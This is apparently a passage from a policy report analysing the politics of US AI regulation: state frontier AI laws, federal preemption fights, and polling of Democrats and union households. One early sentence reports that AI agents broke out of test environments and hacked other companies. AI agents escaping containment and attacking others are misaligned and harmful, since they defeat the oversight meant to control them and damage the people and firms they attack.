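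Hochul then moved towards stricter regulation. In July 2026 she ordered a year-long halt to building large data centres. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, she appeared with Bores and Gounardes and said the state might look into an AI "kill switch", a way to turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a "significant about-face".

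The approaching election is one of several explanations. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and that executives of several major AI companies had called for a slowdown. Newsom had also proposed a kill switch. Hochul therefore had reasons to change her mind apart from the polls, and considering a safeguard did not commit her to anything.

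In November, Hochul beat the Republican Bruce Blakeman by about 20 points and raised her share of the vote in all 62 counties. Weakening the RAISE Act did her no visible harm. But *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters* (Campbell, 2026) reports that her campaign centred on the cost of living and that its advertisements linked Blakeman to Trump. Those advertisements also mentioned the halt to data centres, so her team apparently thought restraining the industry would win votes. Democrats who wanted the original RAISE Act could hardly protest by voting for Blakeman, an ally of a president who was trying to block state AI laws altogether.

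On 20 November, less than three weeks after the election, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers might be inaccurate. Legislators had passed it almost unanimously, and trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The timing of this one veto is weak evidence that she felt freer to side with the industry after the election, because her stated objection was that the bill also covered artistic work and might violate free-speech protections, a problem the RAISE Act did not raise in the same way.

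## Federal preemption: the polls and the Democratic leaders

Democrats were divided over the state bills but mostly united against federal preemption, because the 2025 proposals came from Republicans. Most Democratic voters also opposed preemption.

Republicans tried twice in 2025 to get preemption through Congress. After the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill in July, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, dates the first reports of this plan to 17 November. Opponents of preemption commissioned polls on both attempts.

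### Polls on the moratorium and the defence bill

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, led a coalition of 77 organisations against the moratorium. It surveyed 1,022 voters with Echelon Insights, a firm founded by Republican pollsters, and released the results a week after the House passed the budget bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59 percent opposed a provision that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31 percent.

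The announcement has no figures for Democrats, probably because the group was trying to persuade Republican senators. A rough estimate is still possible. If Republicans were 40 percent of the sample, opposition among everyone else must have averaged

(59 − 0.40 × 50) ÷ 0.60 = 65 percent.

Changing the Republican share by a few points hardly affects the result. But "everyone else" includes independents, so opposition among Democrats alone could have been somewhat higher or lower.

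Other questions in the poll produced bigger majorities, but their wording was more leading. Eighty-one percent agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Seventy percent agreed that Congress should not block state laws because doing so could weaken protections for children. The 59 percent figure is the better measure of opinion on the moratorium, since that question was about the provision itself.

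In June, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, worked with YouGov to poll 763 people who had voted in 2024. At the time, the Senate's version of the moratorium let states regulate AI but cut off some federal funding if they did. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, 55 percent opposed the provision and 18 percent supported it.

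The institute and YouGov polled voters again in November, asking about using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that 57 percent were opposed, 19 percent were in favour and 24 percent were unsure. It breaks down the answers by presidential vote instead of party. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70 percent were opposed and 14 percent were in favour. Harris voters are a reasonable stand-in for Democrats, although they include independents who preferred her to Trump.

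Trump's voters opposed the measure by 43 percent to 25, and 32 percent were unsure. Opposition fell short of a majority, so the Institute for Family Studies was wrong to say the results showed "majorities across parties".

These two polls, taken five months apart, found almost the same totals, so there is no sign that the Senate's 99 to 1 vote or the news coverage of it changed many minds. But the November question asked about both preemption and the use of a military bill to pass it, and a voter might dislike either. It also did not mention any federal rules that might replace the state ones. That was fair because Republican leaders had not published a text at the time, but it means the 70 percent figure does not show opposition to every form of preemption.

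### What Democrats said they would do to their leaders

When AIPI and Beacon asked how a frontier AI bill would affect people's votes, they asked only about politicians who supported it. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, asked about punishment. It commissioned Tavern Research to survey 2,257 likely voters online on 24–25 November 2025, while it was itself campaigning against the defence-bill provision. Demand Progress's *Poll: Voters Want Jeffries & Schumer to Fight AI Deregulation* (2025) gives these results:

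| Tavern Research, November 2025 | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic leaders should oppose–support a preemption bill | 70–15 | 79–4 |
| Less likely–more likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed one | 61–15 | 68–14 |
| Would think less of Jeffries and Schumer if they backed one | 57 | 67 |
| Jeffries and Schumer should work hard to block it | 56 | 62 |
| Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 81 | 81 |
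| Worried that the government will not regulate AI enough | 71 | 71 |

Hakeem Jeffries led the House Democrats and Chuck Schumer led the Senate Democrats. If a third of the respondents were Democrats, the margin of error on the Democratic figures is about 3.6 points before accounting for weighting. The 70 to 15 result is therefore too lopsided to be explained by chance.

The 56 percent is lower than the other Democratic figures about the leaders partly because the alternative was compromise. In the questionnaire published by Demand Progress (2025), respondents chose between leaders who "work hard to block Republicans' policy" and leaders who work with the Trump administration on compromise legislation. Naming Republicans and Trump should have pushed Democrats towards blocking, but 44 percent either preferred a compromise or were not sure.

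A later question told respondents that Democrats opposed the defence-bill provision and considered it unrelated and unpopular, so the answers partly reflect party cues.

The 61 percent who would be less likely to support a Democrat who backed preemption is easy to misread as a forecast. "Less likely" has no size. Suppose each of those Democrats had been 95 percent certain to vote for their party's candidate and was now 93 percent certain. All of them could truthfully say they were less likely, and the candidate would lose

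0.61 × 2 = 1.2 points

among Democrats. If their certainty fell to 75 percent, the loss would be 12 points. The question cannot distinguish between these cases.

The pollster had just told these respondents the candidate's position, so even the smaller loss assumes that every voter knows it. Like AIPI's respondents in 2024, they didn't have to weigh that position against anything else. In a general election, the alternative would usually be a Republican, whose party was the one pushing preemption.

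People also use such questions to express disapproval, since answering doesn't commit them to anything. In the Common Sense Media poll, 52 percent said the moratorium made them less likely to support the budget bill. Most Democrats already opposed that bill, so for them the answer can only have meant that they disliked the moratorium too.

Voters' answers about punishing politicians are therefore better used to rank political risks. A Democrat in Congress could reasonably conclude that supporting preemption would please few of the party's voters and annoy many more, but the poll does not provide a good estimate of how many votes the member would lose as a result.

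### A national standard is not a ban on state laws

Supporters of a single national standard also had polls to cite. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, commissioned Morning Consult to poll 2,065 registered voters on 3–4 June 2025. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) reports that 76 percent preferred a single national policy on AI development and 24 percent wanted states to set their own. TechNet described support as strong across all parties.

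Morning Consult asked again on 22–24 November, as Tavern Research was starting its interviews for Demand Progress. Morning Consult's table, published by TechNet (2025), shows 71 percent for a national policy and 29 percent for "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", although TechNet put 75 percent in its headline. Within about a week, one side could say that voters overwhelmingly wanted national rules, and the other that they overwhelmingly opposed stopping the states.

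In earlier surveys on SB 1047, pollsters asked Californians which level of government should act and got opposite results. Fox News asked a related question in May 2026 (Balara, 2026).

| Poll | Choice offered | Federal | State | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold Decision, August 2024, California | Level at which AI policies are best addressed | 51 | 25 | 24 |
| AIPI and Ball, September 2024, California | Federal rules only, or California leads if Congress does nothing | 34 | 47 | 19 |
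| TechNet, June 2025, national | One national policy, or states set their own | 76 | 24 | Not offered |
| TechNet, November 2025, national | The same | 71 | 29 | Not offered |
| Fox News, May 2026, national | How much responsibility each should have | 51 "a great deal" | 39 "a great deal" | Each rated separately |

The sponsors published no usable Democratic split for the two California questions. Rosenblatt, of Bold Decision, interpreted the 51 to 25 result as a preference for leaving AI to the federal government. But his respondents had just read the hostile description of SB 1047, which mentioned state bureaucrats and jobs leaving. They also could not choose both levels of government.

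A month later, AIPI and Dean Ball added a condition about Congress, asking whether California should lead if Congress remained inactive or whether only the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. California led by 13 points, whereas the federal option had led by 26 in the earlier poll. The questions differed in other ways too, but many people who prefer a federal law in principle would understandably want their state to act when there isn't one.

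The TechNet questions left out that possibility. They also made everyone choose one of two answers, which in November accounted for all 1,978 respondents. Someone who wanted national minimum rules that states could strengthen had no good option. When Echelon asked in May whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI, 73 percent wanted both. In TechNet's June poll, 70 percent thought national standards could still let states address their residents' concerns, so many who chose a national policy may not have thought they were giving up state laws.

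TechNet worded its other questions in a way that encouraged support for a national policy. In November, it noted that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and asked how concerned voters were that this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned. In June, 65 percent of Democrats had a similar concern, compared with 72 percent of Republicans.

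But the preference for national rules probably isn't just a product of wording, and it doesn't contradict opposition to the moratorium. Suppose a Democrat ranks the possible outcomes like this:

1. A strong federal law
2. State laws only
3. No AI laws at all

A voter who prefers federal AI rules to state rules, and state rules to none, will choose national policy when asked whether AI policy should be national or left to the states. She will also oppose the moratorium, because that question asks her to choose between state rules and none. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced much of the confusion in the debate to this difference between the two questions, since the original moratorium would have stopped the enforcement of most state AI laws without providing federal ones.

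In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, written in late 2025, Colorado's Democratic attorney general argued that the best federal framework would preempt state authority in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. He thought broad preemption would be a mistake until Congress had written such a framework. Newsom had taken a similar position when he signed SB 53.

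The polls suggest that many voters agreed with Weiser. In November 2025, 71 percent of respondents in TechNet's poll preferred a single national policy, and 57 percent in the Institute for Family Studies' poll opposed blocking the states. If the two samples represented the same electorate, at least 28 percent of voters (71 + 57 − 100) held both views, and the share could be much higher.

No pollster appears to have asked Democrats about replacing SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a federal frontier AI law, which Congress would later consider. Their answers would presumably depend on whether the federal law was stronger or weaker than the state laws.

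### Polis, Jeffries and the two attempts of 2025

Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, was the most prominent Democrat to support the moratorium. In 2024 he signed a state law on the use of AI in decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and health care, which is not a frontier AI bill. Colorado legislators then failed to agree on changes to the law, and business groups tried and failed to delay it. Polis then backed a federal moratorium, though his office would have preferred one shorter than ten years, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025).

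Polis's office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he wanted to preempt state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out", and warned that differing state laws would leave consumers worse off (*Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*). Polis and Weiser therefore both wanted a national law that superseded state ones, but they disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one.

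Polis took this position a week before Common Sense Media published its poll, so he did not knowingly defy that result. Term limits also barred him from running for governor again in 2026, so Democratic voters in Colorado had no direct way to punish him. No Democratic senator sided with him when the moratorium came to a vote.

After the push for a moratorium moved to the defence bill, rank-and-file Democrats quickly objected. In a letter dated 26 November, published by Matsui's office (2025), House members strongly opposed adding a moratorium to the bill. They addressed the letter to the Republican leaders of both chambers as well as to Jeffries and Schumer. The Congressional Progressive Caucus, which represents the party's left in the House, surveyed its members and officially opposed the provision after a "super-majority" voted to do so. In its statement, the caucus called state laws the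 only protection Americans had against harms from AI.

Jeffries avoided taking a position. On 1 December he said the issue "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", according to Demand Progress, which was criticising him for it. His statement was odd, because Trump had requested the provision for a major bill and members had sent Jeffries a letter objecting to it five days earlier. By 1 December most Democrats and some Republicans opposed the provision, according to *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025).

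The attempt began to collapse the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican who supported preemption, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, and 43 colleagues sent another letter against the provision on 3 December, according to Clarke's office (2025).

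Demand Progress published its poll on 5 December, three days after Scalise's concession, so the poll came too late to explain the provision's failure. The Institute for Family Studies published its results two weeks earlier, so Jeffries could have seen them, but he still declined to take a side afterwards.

Democrats had leverage over the defence bill because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans held only 53 seats. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the preemption language a giveaway to large technology companies. Some Republicans also resisted. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, opposed adding language that the committees' leaders had not agreed on, according to Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium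 pushed by White House* reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the moratorium controversial and said both sides were "kind of dug in".

Jeffries then announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on 9 December, with Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Zoe Lofgren's office, describes its task as developing expertise "in partnership with the innovation community" and others throughout 2026. The commission let Jeffries prepare for legislation while postponing a choice.

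Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws two days later. Jeffries then told The Pavlovic Today, "He doesn't have the authority to do it", and predicted that the courts would strike the order down. He said AI had great benefits but could do harm in the wrong hands, and called for a thoughtful approach instead of a "my-way-or-the-highway executive order".

Jeffries was objecting to the way Trump had acted, so he could still support preemption by Congress later. Other Democrats with influence over AI policy also left that option open. Zoe Lofgren called the order unlawful but invited Trump to work with both parties on a federal standard (Lofgren's office, *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan*, 2025). Ted Lieu objected to banning state rules "in the absence of a federal framework" (Lieu's office, *REP LIEU Statement on Trump’s Executive Order Restricting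 State Regulation of AI*, 2025). Valerie Foushee went further and accused Trump of trampling on states' rights (Foushee's office, *New Dem AI Task Force Chair Slams Trump Administration’s Unconstitutional Executive Order*, 2025).

Even TechNet's November poll offered little support for making AI policy by executive order, with 49 percent of respondents wanting Congress to make the decisions and 17 percent wanting the president to. State Democrats prepared to resist Trump's order. Scott Wiener promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. Colorado continued with its own law even though Trump had singled it out, Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported.

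### A preemption bill with Democratic authors

In June 2026 three House Democrats backed federal preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Peters had also signed the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047.

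Unlike the moratorium, the draft contained federal rules to replace the state ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they managed catastrophic risks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people used AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

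The draft would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, among other laws. Lori Trahan's office (2026) preferred to say that it would "federalize" them. The draft would let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards, as Weiser had recommended.

Trahan was under pressure before anyone had seen the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, launched advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, argued that the draft turned a minimum set by states into a federal maximum, so states could no longer add protections as new dangers appeared.

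The Tech Oversight Project, which also opposed the draft, released a poll of Trahan's district. Sixty-three percent of her constituents opposed efforts to weaken the state's AI laws on catastrophic risk, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. But the question assumed that the draft would weaken protection, which was the point in dispute. A fairer question would have described both the federal rules and the state powers that residents would lose.

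The leaders of Jeffries' commission rejected the draft the day it appeared because they thought it failed to "meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union among the opponents of the draft's preemption clause. Lieu later stressed that the commission did not speak for party leaders or the whole caucus. He planned to give Jeffries a separate proposal by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year".

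Republican leaders were also unenthusiastic about the draft. Scalise supported preemption but wanted the House Energy and Commerce Committee to write the legislation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups objected too. The draft was therefore not about to pass, even without the Democrats' objections.

Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising it, then introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with the same four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee that day. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, calls it a national, risk-based framework for advanced AI.

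Their main concession was to narrow the preemption to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules cover. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office. The office credited the group's criticisms with shaping the revision.

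For state frontier AI laws, however, the new version was worse in one respect, because it dropped the three-year limit on preemption. The narrower clause covered these laws because they address catastrophic risk. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that preemption would be permanent and start immediately, while the private auditors meant to check developers' safety work would take years to establish. The group also found that the new version, unlike SB 53, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

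In other respects the FRONTIER Act was stricter than the laws it would displace. It required outside audits, which legislators had removed from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and it gave the federal government a way to halt a model's release. A Democrat who had supported SB 1047 for its safeguards could reasonably prefer this bill to SB 53. Another might not trust the Trump administration to enforce it and want to keep the state law as a backup. The 2025 polls don't show how many Democrats would take each view.

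### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Three days later, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, described their plans for January. Schumer, the expected majority leader, said his priorities included protecting consumers from data centres' energy costs. Trahan planned to pursue independent evaluation of leading models and to clarify that companies could be liable for harm their systems caused. Greg Casar, chair of the Progressive Caucus, wanted AI executives to testify under oath.

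The Democratic plans in that report did not include either proposing preemption or blocking it. Trahan's support for preemption had not hurt her standing in the party, since Reuters still called her one of its leading voices on AI policy. Lofgren, who hoped to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", which could fit almost any position on state laws.

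Any bill would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, but he also wanted to stop the states from making their own. Democrats could therefore offer preemption in exchange for a federal safety law, much as Trahan had proposed while they were in the minority.

### Party rivalry, voters and the missing federal law

Rivalry with the Trump administration explains much of what Democrats did in 2025. Opposing the moratorium and the executive order let them defend their own states' laws against a president their voters disliked, with little risk to themselves. Jeffries became much blunter after Trump acted alone.

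But rivalry with Trump doesn't explain everything. If it had been Jeffries' main motive, he should have attacked the defence-bill provision as soon as Trump asked for it. His silence suggests that he also had a reason to hold back, perhaps to keep good relations with the industry or room to negotiate. Rivalry also can't fully explain why the commission rejected a draft that three Democrats had helped write. Party strategy may still have played a part, since Lieu expected Democrats to be in a stronger position after the elections.

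Many voters outside the Democratic Party also opposed preemption. In the Demand Progress poll, 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it, compared with 70 percent of Democrats. More Trump voters opposed the defence-bill provision than supported it. Many people seem to have disliked stopping states from regulating AI whichever party proposed it, though Harris voters disliked it considerably more.

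Democratic voters' views gave the party's politicians another reason to do what most of them already wanted, but it is hard to find anyone whose position those views changed. The senators had partisan and policy reasons to strike the moratorium, Polis supported the moratorium despite those views, and Jeffries stayed silent after polls had shown what Democratic voters thought.

The clearest change of course was Trahan's revision in the summer of 2026, after advertisements and a poll in her district. She may have worried about her constituents, but there is better evidence that she was responding to the groups that had criticised the draft. The revision returned to the states the subjects that parents and consumer groups cared about most, but it made the preemption of frontier AI laws permanent, so any pressure from voters did not protect SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

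The most consistent Democratic objection to preemption, made by Lieu, Weiser and the Progressive Caucus, was that Republicans wanted to remove state laws without replacing them. This fits polls in which voters said they wanted both national and state rules. It also leaves Democratic leaders free to accept preemption as part of a federal law, which their voters would probably forgive if the law were strong. A better test of voters' influence would come if Trump agreed to sign only a weak law, and Democratic leaders had to decide whether to give up stronger state laws to get it.

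## Union members and union households: what was measured and what was not

YouGov's September 2024 survey on SB 1047 found 78 percent support in union households, the same as in other households. It seems to be the only poll on a state frontier AI bill with a published figure for union households. That figure is national, so it doesn't describe Californians. There appears to be no comparable figure for SB 53, the RAISE Act or federal preemption, and none for union members on any of the four measures.

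Most of the pollsters published no separate results for union members or households. AIPI did not show union households in its July 2024 results on SB 1047 or in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), whose 82 pages of tables break down a survey of 1,007 likely voters by sex, party, race, education, age and presidential vote. The published summary of David Binder Research's poll on SB 1047 has no union figure, and Shelter gave none when he announced Beacon's poll on the RAISE Act. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) breaks down answers on preemption only by party.

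The Carnegie researchers asked Californians about union membership but published no results for it. Siena Research Institute's regular polls of New York voters have a union-household column. Its *ICS Q1 2026 AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a March survey on AI, has columns for religion and for children in the household but none for unions.

We would have learned more about union households from one question on SB 1047 in a poll of about 4,200 voters than from all the polls on the bill combined. The year before the legislature passed SB 1047, the University of California's Berkeley IGS Poll (2023) asked voters about deepfakes and AI in elections and published the answers by union household. The same pollsters' August 2026 survey of 4,207 registered voters included 989 in union households, enough for a margin of error of about 3 points before weighting. They also published separate results for the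 537 Democrats in those households.

YouGov's figure was 78 percent for both union and other households, but this is weak evidence that they agreed. If a fifth of its 1,136 respondents lived in union households, the margin of error on the difference was nearly 8 points, so the poll could have missed a moderate gap. The question's one-sided wording may also have hidden disagreement by persuading most respondents. A union electrician and a software salesman might both want "reasonable safeguards" against blackouts but disagree once they read about the cost to companies.

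### Polls about AI at work

The AFL-CIO, the union federation, commissioned a poll with far more union respondents. David Binder Research, the firm that had polled Californians on SB 1047, interviewed 1,164 registered voters in mid-April 2026, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. They included an oversample of 364 union members, meaning the firm deliberately interviewed more members than a normal sample would contain. The margin of error for 364 people is about 5 points before weighting, which is small enough to show roughly what union members thought.

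AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, dated 13 May and reprinted in The Stand's *Polling shows massive support for workers-first AI protections* (2026), gives only two figures for union households, and neither concerns a law. Union households had a net score of +62 for seeing AI as a matter of privacy and +61 for seeing it as a matter of freedom. The net score is presumably the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed.

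The other published results cover the whole sample and are mostly about the workplace:

| What respondents were asked to support | Percent |
|---|---|
| A human must make the final decision on matters affecting individual workers | 95 |
| Employers must say in advance if they use AI to monitor workers | 94 |
| Guardrails against misuse of AI in the workplace | 92 |
| Workers should have a say in how technology for their work is designed | 85 |
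| Stronger union contracts | 75 |

The poll tested the federation's own programme, which grew out of principles in AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) about safety at work, worker input and collective bargaining. SB 53, a frontier AI bill, requires companies such as OpenAI to publish safety plans, but it does not stop a warehouse from using software to discipline its staff. Someone who supports both SB 53 and a law against such software may have different reasons for each.

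Support above 90 percent also suggests that the questions were easy to agree with. Few people would object to a human having the final say over someone's job unless they had also read about the possible drawbacks. Even so, the wording or the survey made some difference. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports that 85 percent thought workers must know if AI is monitoring them, 9 points below the figure in People's World. The difference may be because the AFL-CIO drew on surveys by the progressive firm Data for Progress as well as Binder's poll.

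The federation described its respondents as "working people", although Binder had interviewed registered voters and the announcement gives a separate result for "those currently working". The federation had an interest in the broader description because it was presenting unions as the institution Americans trusted to protect them from AI. In the poll, 38 percent of voters did rate unions positively on this, compared with 17 percent for the Democratic Party. These figures measure what voters in general thought of unions, not what union members thought of AI developers.

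Another poll often relevant to claims about labor was sponsored by Working Families Power, an advocacy group that works with the left-wing Working Families Party. Its partner, which The New Republic calls the Justice Research Fund, contacted 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. Seventy-three percent were concerned that AI would cause job losses in the United States, and 62 percent worried about their own job or income, or those of people close to them. Sixty percent wanted a pause on building data centers while their effects were studied.

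The policy questions were about compensation for lost work. Common Dreams reports that 84 percent supported free training for workers displaced by AI, 79 percent supported making companies share the gains from AI with their workers, and 69 percent supported taxing large companies that replaced workers with AI. The sponsor had a stake in these answers too. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) describes the party's plan for the midterms, which would respond to AI job losses by placing people in union jobs.

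Neither news report has a figure for union members, and working-class voters are a poor substitute for them. The pollsters defined the working class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings. That definition might leave out a schoolteacher with a master's degree and a mortgage, who may well belong to a union, and would probably include a cook who rents and has no savings, even though most people in his position have no union.

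### Union leaders and their members

Union leaders took clear positions on the bills and on preemption. SEIU California backed SB 1047, and AIPI and Dean Ball listed it among the bill's supporters in their joint poll. The AFL-CIO opposed both attempts at preemption in 2025. These positions do not necessarily reflect the views of union members, though the AFL-CIO encouraged that reading. AFL-CIO (2025), a letter to members of the House on 20 November, was written on behalf of 64 unions "representing nearly 15 million working people".

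Liz Shuler, the federation's president, argued in the letter that people wanted AI rules. She cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of US adults favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down, but she cited no survey of union members. Calemine (2025), the federation's letter to senators on 30 June, also contains no evidence of members' opinions. In it, Jody Calemine, the federation's director of government affairs, argued that a proposed compromise to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five was worse than the original because it could also stop people from suing AI companies under long-standing common law.

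The leaders' positions are still some evidence of what members think. Members elect union officers, directly or through delegates, and would soon complain if an officer got pensions or pay badly wrong, so leaders are fairly good guides to opinion on subjects that members follow. Few members can have followed the thresholds in SB 1047, so an officer could have supported or opposed the bill without much risk of objections from members. The AFL-CIO's case against preemption also rested largely on harms at work, such as discrimination and privacy violations, and a member who fully agreed with it might still have had no view on catastrophic risk.

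*The Varied Voice of Labor* (Hertel-Fernandez, Kiefel and Yan, 2025), published by Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, provides the best recent evidence on how closely members follow their unions in politics. It reports a YouGov survey of 1,634 union members and 1,366 non-union workers, conducted between 24 January and 12 February 2025. The survey covered the 2024 election, inflation and labor policy, but not AI.

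Union members were more Democratic than other workers, though far from uniformly. Fifty-six percent said they had voted for Kamala Harris and 32 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 48 and 36 percent of non-union workers. The differences between unions were much larger:

| Union | Respondents | Harris | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Education Association (teachers) | 157 | 77 | 15 |
| American Federation of Teachers | 98 | 75 | 14 |
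| SEIU (mainly service and care workers) | 194 | 57 | 27 |
| AFSCME (public employees) | 125 | 52 | 32 |
| Teamsters (drivers and warehouse workers) | 72 | 33 | 49 |

The samples are small, and the margin of error on the Teamsters' Harris figure is about 12 points. But the gap between the Teamsters and the teachers is more than 40 points, which is too large to be explained by chance. A politician's position that pleases one union's members may therefore not please another's.

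Many members hear little about politics from their unions. Fifty-six percent said nobody from their local union had asked them to do anything political in the past year, which included a presidential election. These were modest requests, such as sharing information, attending an event or contacting an official. Only 17 percent said their union had asked them to contact a state official. If California members were typical, about five in six got no request from their union to contact a state official about anything in the year of SB 1047.

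Unions were better at passing on information. Nearly 80 percent of members heard from their local union about state or local government at least once a year, and 42 percent heard at least monthly. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also found that members who heard from their union about the federal government at least monthly were unaware of about one of nine Biden administration labor policies on average, compared with three for members who never heard. Members who were already interested in politics may have paid more attention to what their unions sent, so the difference doesn't prove that the messages informed them.

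SEIU members were among the best informed by this measure, with only about 15 percent saying they never heard from their local union about state or local government. Yet 44 percent had received no political request, and more than a quarter had voted for Trump, whom their union opposed. SEIU California may have told its members about SB 1047, and many may have agreed with it, but the leadership's endorsement does not establish either.

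On one AI-related measure, opinion in union households can be compared with the leaders' position, and the two differ. In June 2026, just after the New York legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centres, Siena Research Institute (2026) asked 1,120 registered voters whether the moratorium would be good or bad for the state. In union households, 58 percent said good and 20 percent said bad, compared with 42 and 21 percent in other households. About 280 respondents lived in union households, so after weighting, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is a little over 8 points. The 16-point gap in the share who said good is much too large to attribute to chance.

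That same month, Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported from the AFL-CIO's convention that union leaders did not support a moratorium on data centres and saw the building work as a source of union jobs. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders were speaking nationally, while Siena's respondents were New Yorkers, some of whom only lived with a union member. A nurse may also see little benefit in the jobs for electricians that an electricians' union values highly. Still, inferring the opinion of union households from the leaders' statements would have given the wrong result in New York.

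### An estimate from party figures

Without a measurement, we could try to work out union households' support for SB 1047 from the parties they belong to. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 71 percent of Democrats, 51 percent of independents and 44 percent of Republicans supported the bill. Suppose union households were 50 percent Democratic, 25 percent independent and 25 percent Republican. Their support would then be

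0.50 × 71 + 0.25 × 51 + 0.25 × 44 = 59 percent,

the same as among all Californians in the poll.

The assumed share of Democrats is reasonable. *Tabulations Reporting California Registered Voters About the Impact that Different Candidate Descriptors* (DiCamillo, 2026), the Berkeley poll of August 2026, reports that registered Democrats were 48 percent of voters in union households and 45 percent of those in other households. That small difference fits the Harvard survey, in which union members were much more likely than other workers to vote for Harris in the Midwest but hardly more likely in strongly Democratic regions.

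The exact party mix also doesn't matter much. With 48 percent Democrats, the estimate is 61 percent if everyone else was independent and 57 percent if everyone else was Republican. Sampling error in AIPI's figures could move the estimate about 5 points in either direction.

The calculation assumes that Democrats in union households have the same opinions as other Democrats, and likewise for independents and Republicans. Because union households in California had nearly the same party mix as everyone else, the estimate had to be close to the statewide figure. It is therefore not evidence that union households agreed with other Californians.

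Democrats in union households sometimes differ from other Democrats. DiCamillo found that 66 percent of them would be more inclined to support a self-described democratic socialist candidate, compared with 56 percent of Democrats in other households. The two groups had 537 and 1,573 respondents, so the gap is probably real.

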